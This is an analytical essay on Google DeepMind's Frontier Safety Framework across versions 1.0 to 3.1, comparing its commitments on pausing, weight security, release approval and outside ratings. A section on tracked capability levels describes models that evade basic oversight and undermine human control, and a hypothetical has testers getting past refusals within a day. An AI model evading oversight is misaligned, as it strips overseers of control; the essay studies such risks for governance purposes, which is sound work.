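# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: how firmly does it commit to safeguards?

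## What is the Frontier Safety Framework, and what would count as a commitment in it?

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's set of published rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable AI models, chiefly the Gemini family. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or speeding up AI research so much that society can no longer manage the technology. Google deals with other harms under its general AI Principles. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, followed by version 2.0 (4 February 2025), version 3.0 (22 September 2025) and version 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

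Google wrote the first version of the framework to address dangers that it said its models could not yet pose. Much of the text therefore describes what the company will do later, and its value to outsiders depends on how firmly it commits the company to doing it.

### Who wrote it, and why in May 2024

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is seven pages long and ends with a list of names. Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah and six colleagues developed it under seven senior people, including Demis Hassabis (then DeepMind's chief executive), Shane Legg, Allan Dafoe and Tom Lue. Google also thanks METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work, according to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

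Version 3.1 lists no authors, and Google DeepMind has changed since publishing it. Hassabis moved to a chairman's role in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind into its own global affairs organisation.

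The approach was not Google's invention. Version 1.0 draws on "responsible capability scaling", an idea that METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government had all described in 2023. The UK government gave it a demanding definition: a company fixes risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each one, and stands ready to pause development or deployment if those mitigations are not in place. ("Mitigation" is the usual word in these documents for a safeguard, meaning any measure that reduces the risk.)

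Google probably published the framework that Friday because it wanted to have one out before the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies that opened the following Tuesday. The main promise under discussion there was to publish such a framework. Dragan and her co-authors do not mention a summit in their announcement, but Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported on launch day that DeepMind would discuss the framework in Seoul. Before the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British officials had also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

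### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more joined later. The official text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a plain copy. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

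The companies agreed to set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They would also explain how they chose these thresholds and give specific examples. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

The signatories promised less on safeguards than the 2023 British definition called for. Each must "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" to keep risks within the thresholds, but need not list the mitigations. A company could arguably meet this requirement by describing a sound method for choosing safeguards later, without naming any it must use.

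The 
document's strongest language is about stopping. Companies are to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. They "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below that threshold. The UK government's press release for the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, puts this pledge near the top. In it, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Tom Lue, speaking for DeepMind, said the commitments would help establish best practices among leading developers.

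The signatories kept some discretion. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they say so publicly and give reasons. Each company also assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough, involving outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate".

### From the first test to the decision to release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centers on the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of capability at which a model, without safeguards, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need to contribute. The framework has five CCLs. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons describes a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm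 "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

Before Google first releases a new Gemini model outside the company, it runs early warning evaluations, which test how close the model is to a CCL, such as one for CBRN. Evaluators work from specific threat scenarios and try to give the model the extra software and computing time that real users would probably add, because the model can look less capable without them. Later versions of the model go through the full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for release.

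The results may cross an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the CCL as a buffer. Crossing it means that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The threshold need not be a test score, since Google may also draw on expert opinion and other information.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. It estimates how near the model is to the CCL, analyses the risk, and consults experts inside and outside the company "as needed". Most plans will centre on applying safeguards. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold.

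The safeguards come in two kinds. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft or tampering, because someone who steals the weights can remove any protections Google trained into the model. Deployment safeguards counter harmful use of a deployed model or harmful behaviour by it. They include training the model to refuse requests, monitoring conversations, closing accounts, verifying users, and paying people who find ways around the defences.

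For security, Google uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says the top level could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most cyber-capable institutions in the world.

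For the CBRN threshold, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", its own addition to RAND's scale. This level adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to RAND's second level, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The highest level Google recommends is 4, for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures RAND lists under each, so each level indicates what kind of attacker to stop without specifying how.

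Before deploying a model, Google assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It considers how well they hold up under attack, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and what the public can already do with rival models. If the model has reached a CCL, deployment also requires a safety case, a written argument, open to assessment, that the severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Google releases the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, accepts the result.

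### Telling a commitment from an intention

A sentence in the Frontier Safety Framework counts as a checkable commitment if it specifies an action and what triggers it. The wording must also be binding ("will" rather than "may" or "aim to"), and there must be few exceptions, none so broad that Google could always use it to avoid acting.

The reasoning resembles the standard that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, take from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They want frameworks to say that if a measure of risk reaches a given level, a measure of the safeguards' effectiveness must reach a corresponding level. They single out phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word. This also has some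 legal importance, because California's SB 53 provides for fines when a large developer violates its own framework.

Here are two clauses about biological weapons. Both are invented, and neither comes from Google. The first is firm:

> If a model crosses the alert threshold for biological weapons, Google will not release it to the public until a filter blocks 99 per cent of the requests in a fixed test set and an outside laboratory has confirmed the result.

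The second is soft:

> As models approach concerning levels of biological capability, Google may consider additional mitigations where appropriate, taking into account the benefits of broad access.

Google could break the first clause, and a journalist could show that it had from the release date and the laboratory's report. It is hard to think of anything Google could do that would break the second. Its trigger ("concerning levels") is vague, it specifies no action, "may consider" creates no obligation, and the closing words would permit almost any decision. Even with the first clause, though, outsiders won't know that it applies unless Google discloses that a model has crossed the threshold.

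Most real sentences fall between these two, with a clear trigger attached to a vague action, or a firm "will" followed by a broad exception. The test also measures only firmness, so a clause would pass even if it bound a company, without exceptions, to a filter that any competent chemist could get around in an afternoon.

### Outcome, process or particular safeguard

Two people can agree on what the framework says and still disagree about whether it commits Google to safeguards, usually because they have different kinds of commitment in mind.

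A company can commit to an outcome, as Google does when it writes that a model that has reached a misuse CCL will go to outside users only once safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. The stopping pledge made at Seoul is of this type. So is OpenAI's commitment, in an equivalent policy that METR quotes, not to deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The wording there is binding and the trigger fairly clear, but each company decides for itself what "acceptable" or "sufficiently" means.

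A company can instead commit to a process in which it runs the evaluations, develops and tests safeguards, writes the safety case, and submits it for approval. Most of what Google says about deployment safeguards takes this form, and Google says it chose a "procedural approach". An outsider with access to the paperwork can check whether Google followed the steps, but Google could follow every step carefully and still approve weak protections.

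The company can also commit to a particular safeguard, such as the filter in the invented clause. This kind of commitment is the easiest to verify and the least common in the framework. Google lists deployment measures that its suite of safeguards "may include". The security levels are closer to commitments of this kind, since each CCL has one, but Google presents them as recommendations for the whole industry.

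Google argues in its defence that it cannot always know in advance which safeguards will suit models more capable than today's, so it may settle the specific ones when a model reaches the threshold. This worry is reasonable, because a filter specified in 2024 might be useless against the misuse of a 2026 model, and keeping a promise to use it would then achieve nothing. Stelling and colleagues start from the same uncertainty but argue for specifying safeguards beforehand, with a pause as the fallback if the safeguards are not ready, because capabilities can arrive suddenly, perhaps before adequate protections exist.

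## What does each version say Google will do when a model nears a threshold?

The framework's first version included the fallback that Stelling and colleagues want, a pause when safeguards are not ready. Google weakened it in the second version and dropped it from the third. But over the same period, Google attached a security level to each misuse threshold and required internal approval before more kinds of release, so the commitments did not weaken in every respect across the four versions.

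Version 3.1 still seems to be in force. It is the last entry on Google DeepMind's list of versions, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both Critical and Tracked Capability Levels. Only version 3.1 includes Tracked Capability Levels.

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
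| Pausing | Google "would" hold work or add protocols | The response plan "may involve" a hold | No mention | No mention |
| Security for the biological weapons CCL | No level assigned | RAND level 2 | Level 2, or security Google "otherwise" finds adequate | Level 2+, or security Google "otherwise" finds adequate |
| Deployment safeguards | Levels 0 to 3, none assigned to a CCL | Safety case at a CCL | Safety case at a CCL | Risk assessment at a TCL or CCL, plus a safety case at a CCL |
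| What needs approval | Not stated | General public release | Any external release; large internal use at AI research CCLs | Any external release; high-risk internal use at AI research and misalignment thresholds |
| Who approves | Not stated | Corporate bodies, with three councils as examples | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Grounds for accepting the risk | No list | No list | "if, for example" | "if" |

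### Pausing

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* said what Google would do if a model crossed the alert threshold before its safeguards were ready. Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early warning test, so it could add protocols and keep working instead of pausing. Either way, it had to "ensure" that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that no model at a CCL was released without appropriate deployment safeguards. This is arguably a stronger promise than the hold, because it covers training as well as release, but it is weakened because Google had not defined "appropriate" for any CCL.

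Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) made the hold optional. If the readily available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until Google can apply adequate ones. Google added this condition for ending a pause, but removed the promise that no model would reach a CCL unprotected.

Neither Version 3.0 (2025) nor Version 3.1 (2026) of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* contains a sentence about putting anything on hold. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* without mentioning that such a sentence had been removed.

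Under both of these versions, Google can still block a release, because a model that has reached a CCL goes to outside users only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. For a model at a misuse threshold, Google requires adequate deployment safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google also makes adequate security a condition of "further development or deployment", but it doesn't say what happens if security falls short, so a halt to training is at most implied.

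### Protecting the weights

Version 1.0 described the most concrete security measures of any version, in five levels, but Google assigned none of these levels to its seven CCLs. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. At level 3, developers could reach a model only through tamper-resistant workstations that log what they do, and at level 4 almost no human could access the weights. Under "Future work", Google promised plans that would "map the CCLs to the security and deployment levels".

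Version 2.0 added the security half of that mapping, using RAND's levels instead of Google's own. Google recommended level 2 for the CBRN and cyber CCLs. It recommended level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress (for example, by doubling the 2020–2024 rate) and level 4 for a model that can run the whole process of AI research at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that these recommendations are meant for the whole industry because one company's security precautions are worth much less if others don't take them.

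The 2025 version's RAND level 2 for biological weapons looks like a cut but may not be one. Google had equated even level 1 on its 2024 scale with roughly RAND level 3, but it had never promised level 1 for biology. It also cited a RAND working paper in 2024 and the finished report in 2025, so the two sets of RAND levels may not correspond.

Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to Security Level 2+ for all three misuse CCLs, which cover CBRN, cyber, and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the harmful manipulation CCL if it can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Security Level 2+ "may include", but need not include, staff vetting, dedicated insider-risk teams, checks for tampering with training data, and mock attacks by testers imitating well-resourced hackers. Google deliberately did not design the level to stop the most capable states. It accepts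 that those states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but reasons that defenders can adapt and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, counts the new level among the update's main improvements. The exceptions make the improvement smaller than it looks. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, a model passes if its security reaches the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google's example of adequate security is protection that matches that of other models with similar capabilities. Google may also disregard the recommended level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

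Google loosened its comparison with other companies' models between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, Google said it might adjust a security level if its model was much like widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0, Google compares its model with public ones "that have weaker security applied", whether or not those have done any harm. This is partly reasonable, because securing a model achieves little when a thief can get a similar one elsewhere. But if every company followed the same rule, the least careful company would determine the security level for all of them.

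Google did remove a much wider escape clause. In version 2.0, but not version 1.0, Google wrote that "our adoption of the protocols described in this Framework may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Read literally, this made everything in the document conditional on what competitors did. Since version 3.0, Google has written only that its safeguards will protect society effectively if others provide similar protection, which concerns how well the safeguards would work, not whether Google will apply them.

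### Approving a release

Google has come closest to a measurable deployment safeguard with "Deployment Level 2" in version 1.0. At this level, Google would set a target for the safeguards' robustness, aiming to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. It would release the model only after a red team (testers who try to break the protections) had helped show that the safeguards met the target. Level 3 called for near-certainty that nobody could reach the dangerous capability, and Google admitted that achieving this was an open research problem. But it described all of these levels as illustrative and assigned none of them to a CCL.

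In version 2.0, Google replaced the levels with one procedure for every misuse CCL, which a footnote says it derived from Deployment Level 2. Developers would build safeguards, test them and write a safety case, and a "corporate governance body" would decide whether the case was adequate. This procedure applied far more widely than the old Level 2, which had not been tied to any particular CCL. But Google dropped the target, so it no longer had to set any figure before seeing the results. It also required approval only for "general availability", meaning public release without significant restrictions, so it could run a limited preview without approval.

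Google closed that gap in version 3.0 by requiring an approved safety case before any external deployment of a model at a CCL. For the AI research CCLs, it extended the requirement to large internal deployments because, as Flynn and colleagues explain, these can also pose risks. Google also began allowing the writers of safety cases to conclude that releasing its model "is less likely to materially increase risk" if another company's public model has reached the same CCL with less effective safeguards.

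Version 3.1 changed "large scale" internal deployment to "high-risk" internal deployment. Google's examples are automating AI research and building internal security infrastructure, so a high-risk use by a small team now counts. Under a footnote, Google may skip the full capability assessment for small private trials if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached the threshold.

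In version 3.0, Google wrote that it would deem the risk from a model at a CCL acceptable "if, for example", its deployment safeguards and security were adequate. This left Google free to accept the risk on other grounds. In version 3.1, Google also deleted "for example", so the two conditions now read as the complete list, although both still depend on Google's own assessment.

It has become harder to tell who makes that assessment. Under version 2.0, when a model crossed an alert threshold, the response plan had to be approved by bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 names no councils and requires approval only for the later safety case, not the response plan. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph governance section that refers to clearly allocated responsibilities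 but doesn't list them. The GovAI reviewer of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### When Google chooses the safeguards

Version 3.1 is the first in which Google says it may wait until a model reaches a tracked or critical capability level before choosing specific safeguards. Google writes that they "may be determined" then, so it can also choose them earlier, and elsewhere it says that it applies safeguards before a threshold "where appropriate". But a model could now reach a critical capability level for which Google had chosen no specific safeguards, without Google having violated the framework.

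In versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google listed preparing mitigation plans "in advance" among the core components of any such framework. From version 3.0, Google instead calls the plans "proactive", a word that could describe a plan that only sets out how Google will choose safeguards later.

Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model triggered an alert while still far from the CCL, Google's response plan might add further capability tests. Version 3.1 replaced this with the option of moving the alert threshold. Moving a threshold that triggers alerts too early is reasonable, but unless Google publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it made the change for that reason or because the alert was inconvenient.

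The glossary also makes it less clear which models a response plan covers. In the main text, Google says it will assess the model that triggered the alert and draw up a response plan based on that assessment, but in the glossary, the purpose of response plans is "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL". On that reading, Google could release the flagged model while it prepared for later ones.

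### Tracked Capability Levels

Google has set two Tracked Capability Levels. Each has its own definition, based on lesser harm than a CCL, and is not meant as an early warning for one. Reaching a Tracked Capability Level has consequences even if the model never comes near the CCL.

A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google must then assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the governance function must accept it before external release, but no safety case is required. Google also recommends no security level for the TCL, so a model can meet the security condition only if Google finds the existing protection adequate or favours open release. The GovAI reviewer welcomes the earlier layer of risk management but points out that Google never explains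 where "significant" harm becomes "severe". This makes it hard to tell how much sooner than the CCL the new threshold applies.

A model reaches the other TCL, for stealth and situational awareness, when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google used almost the same definition for a *critical* level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, so it has moved an existing threshold down a rank.

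Google's duties became firmer despite the lower rank. In version 3.0, Google called its whole approach to misalignment "illustrative only" and said that it "may" monitor such a model's written reasoning. Under version 3.1, Google will assess the risks periodically, and if internal use would be unacceptably risky without extra safeguards such as monitoring, "these will be applied". Google can also accept the risk if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered a model that might undermine human control even while Google monitors its reasoning.

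### A model trips the biological weapons alert

Suppose a new Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for biological weapons in Google's tests, and testers can get past its refusals within a day. A competitor already sells a model about as capable with weaker filters, and Google plans to launch its own model publicly in six weeks.

Under version 1.0, Google must write a response plan. Because its safeguards are not ready, it must also either pause the work or add protocols, and it could choose a more precise test instead of a pause. If that test shows the model is safely below the CCL, Google can go ahead with the launch. If the model is at the CCL, Google needs "appropriate" safeguards before release, but it has not decided whether refusals that last a day are appropriate or how well it should protect the weights.

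Version 2.0 requires Google to estimate how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and to get its response plan approved. Google may pause but doesn't have to. If the model has reached the CCL, Google must have an approved safety case before launching it publicly, and the framework recommends RAND level 2 security. Google could meanwhile offer a restricted preview to selected customers. The people who approve the safety case decide how well the filters must work.

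Under version 3.0, the preview would also need an approved safety case, in which Google could cite the competitor's weaker filters. But the safety case is required only if the model reaches the CCL. If Google concludes that the model has crossed the alert threshold but is just below the CCL, it deems the risk acceptable, and the launch goes ahead in six weeks without a safety case.

Version 3.1 makes that outcome less likely, because Google also has to check the model against the CBRN TCL. If the model has reached it, Google must wait to launch until the governance function accepts the remaining risk. At the CCL, Google also needs a safety case and either Security Level 2+ or security it otherwise finds adequate. It can wait until then to choose its filters, and the text doesn't specify how long they must withstand an attack. Google could keep training the model the whole time, as long as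 it considered the security adequate.

None of the four versions requires Google to tell the public that a model has triggered an alert. Since version 2.0, Google has said it aims to inform "appropriate government authorities", but only if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

### Firmer about release, softer about stopping

Google's commitments became firmer mainly for external release. The 2024 version listed possible safeguards but didn't tie any of them to a threshold. The current version requires a safety case and a decision to accept the risk before a model at a CCL goes to any outside user, but it sets no firm standard for that approval.

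Google's commitments to test models and to update their safety cases after release have become softer. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3.1, the only fixed deadline for a full assessment is the first external release. Google said in version 2.0 that it "will" update the safety case after release through red-teaming and new threat models. Since version 3.0, it has said that it "may" do so.

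How much this matters depends on the danger. Someone who wants Gemini's help with a biological weapon needs access to the model, so a strict release decision and good security would cover most of that risk. A model that speeds up AI research or evades oversight could do harm inside Google before any release. For that danger, the lost promise to hold development is the more serious change, and Google's review of high-risk internal uses only partly replaces it, because training can continue during the review.

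## Do outside raters count these promises as commitments?

Outside raters mostly do not count these promises as commitments. They give Google credit for its security levels and, since April 2026, for its lower thresholds. They mark it down because outsiders cannot tell from the framework what Google will do when a model becomes dangerous, or who will decide.

### The first reviews, in 2024

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety, reviewed version 1.0 within days of its release and found no commitments in it. Google had described levels of security and deployment safeguards without connecting any of them to a test result. Zvi Mowshowitz largely agreed in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). He called the document "weak and unambitious" and repeated Stein-Perlman's observation that the word "commit" does not appear in it. He described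 the section on safeguards as a box labelled "mitigation plan here". He still thought any framework was far better than none, because critics can only improve a plan they can see.

Mowshowitz was more generous about pausing. He wrote that if a model reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the safeguards were ready, Google promised to halt development and deployment until it had fixed the problem.

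The text does not fully support his reading, because Google could also add protocols and continue. The promise that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security supports it better. If Google could not secure a model in time, it could keep that promise only by stopping, so "no commitments" is slightly too harsh. But Google did not define "appropriate" and only aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, so nobody could have shown in 2024 that it had broken the promise. In practice, Stein-Perlman was closer to the truth.

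### SaferAI's marks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team expected low scores because the criteria came from older industries, which have had decades to develop such practices.

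The raters scored version 3.0. Google released it during the study, and the raters re-marked the criteria it affected. The scores therefore don't reflect anything Google added in version 3.1, such as the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) or Security Level 2+.

| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
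| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best mark on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Google did best on risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves. It got 50 per cent for defining deployment safeguards precisely at each threshold, and no company scored higher. SaferAI was fairly lenient here, because Google lists only measures that its safeguards "may include". Google got 25 per cent for showing that such measures would be enough, because it describes a process for testing them but offers no evidence in advance. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a numerical target for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them.

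Google scored better on security, earning 75 per cent for attaching a RAND security level to its thresholds and giving reasons for each. It was one of only two companies to score above zero for a quantitative security standard. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are more precise about security than about misuse because they can draw on established cybersecurity practice.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received the highest mark on pausing, 50 per cent. Google and the seven other companies all scored 25 per cent or below. It seems unlikely that Google could have done better with a version that no longer mentioned a hold. The standard for 50 per cent was not high, since xAI met it by writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

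Governance was Google's worst area, and only Magic and Cohere, two much smaller companies, scored lower. Google named no executive responsible for risk and no board committee, and it lost marks for no longer naming its safety councils.

Stelling and colleagues list five changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 that lowered Google's score, including one to the thresholds. In one AI research threshold, Google replaced the 2020–2024 rate of progress with unspecified "historical rates", which makes it harder to show that a model has crossed it. Google also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one.

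The list is somewhat one-sided about version 3.0 because it leaves out two improvements. Version 3.0 requires an approved safety case more widely, and it removes the clause that let Google make the whole framework depend on its competitors.

### How Meta came out ahead

In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also ranks Google higher. The rankings differ mainly because Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, while the other two also counted things like safety research and the reports companies publish about their models. Meta's framework had more explicit threat scenarios and more detail on monitoring after release, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

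The one-point gap between Google and Meta means very little. SaferAI weights its four areas equally, and averaging the figures in the table puts Meta about three-quarters of a point ahead. Raising two criteria of average weight from 25 to 50 per cent would close the gap. Google's 14-point deficit to Anthropic is more significant, and comes mostly from governance and risk treatment.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge two limits to scoring companies on text alone. A company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers also mark whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could earn high marks for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. A fuller look at Google's practice could plausibly raise its score, given how much safety research it does, or lower it, given its record on publishing model reports. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped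 write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute convenes a panel of outside experts who give each company letter grades. One of the areas they grade is the safety framework.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: safety framework | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind: overall | C- | C | C |
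| Anthropic: safety framework | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI: safety framework | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta: safety framework | D+ | D+ | C- |

Google's framework was at version 2.0 when the Future of Life Institute published its July *AI Safety Index* (2025). By the December *AI Safety Index* (2025), Google had published version 3.0 and the institute's panel had raised the company's grade by a full letter. Over the same period, SaferAI took marks off for the new wording. The July 2026 edition of the index covers version 3.1.

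In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers credited Google with a sound mapping of RAND security levels to its thresholds, but their complaints were more serious. One reviewer judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework, and the institute recommends that Google "reverse the backsliding". Reviewers also criticised "a lack of clear decision-making authority" and the absence of any internal or external audit. The institute adds that it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of Google's executives.

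Reviewers also complained that "all the developers" need not apply their frameworks strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. That was a fair description of version 2.0 of Google's framework, but in version 3.1 competitors affect only particular judgements, such as whether security is adequate.

The panellists' comments are more useful than their grades. The seven panellists weigh the evidence as they see fit, not all of them grade every area, and the Future of Life Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Google's drop from C+ to C could reflect the text of version 3.1, stricter grading after several companies had backed away from pausing, or the arrival of a new panellist. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that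 several panellists share its concerns. The institute's grades are also not fully independent of SaferAI's, because SaferAI supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for this area, though it did none of the scoring.

A GovAI staff member who reviewed *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in a personal capacity was more favourable, calling the update a "meaningful improvement". The reviewer welcomes the earlier thresholds and the higher security level, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework, where Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second one to satisfy regulators. But the reviewer also finds that Google still relies on its own judgement. Google says it may engage outside parties "as needed" but doesn't say when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports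 under certain conditions.

### Do Google's reasons hold up?

Google does not seem to have answered these raters point by point, but in its framework and announcements it gives roughly four reasons for staying flexible: the science is immature, safeguards must fit the case, excessive caution would hold back innovation, and one company's precautions achieve little if its rivals do not match them. Each reason might excuse Google from naming particular safeguards in advance, but it is a separate question whether they also excuse it from a firm duty to stop when no adequate safeguard is ready.

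Because the science is immature, Google has good reason not to name safeguards years ahead, but it can still promise to stop until it has an adequate one. The less Google knows about which protections will work, the more it needs a plan for the case where none do. A reasonable objection is that the tests are immature too, so an automatic pause might halt a harmless model for months. Google could address this by requiring a pause only when a CCL is confirmed, and having the alert threshold trigger only further investigation.

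Google also says that it will tailor safeguards to the model and the risk. A filter suited to a public chatbot may be useless for a model that only a few vetted laboratories can use, which is another reason not to commit to a fixed list of safeguards. Google could still commit to a fixed standard by leaving the choice of filters open and stating how often testers may get past them, much as it sketched for Deployment Level 2 in version 1.0. Any such number would depend on the test, and a company might learn to pass the test without becoming safer, but outsiders could at least check whether Google had met the standard.

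Harm to innovation is a sensible consideration in deciding how strict the safeguards should be, and Google takes it into account when setting security levels. It is a weak argument against a duty to stop, because that duty would apply only where Google had already found the risk of severe harm unacceptable. Google would then have to argue that the benefits of going ahead were worth an unacceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3.0 mentions balancing safety with innovation but gives no method for doing so.

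The last of the four arguments is that if Google pauses and a less careful rival doesn't, the dangerous capability will be developed anyway and Google will lose its lead. This is the only one of the four that bears directly on stopping. Stelling and colleagues take it seriously. They cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. They also cite the opposite worry, that comparisons with competitors lower everyone's standards.

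Even this argument supports a promise to stop with an exception more than it supports making no such promise. It is strongest when a comparable model is already public and much weaker when Google is the first to reach a threshold, a case worth planning for at a frontier company. Google could promise to stop unless a rival had already released something similar. Meta's framework, as SaferAI scored it, came close to this. Meta would stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google's pledge at Seoul to stop was stricter, with no exception for what competitors do.

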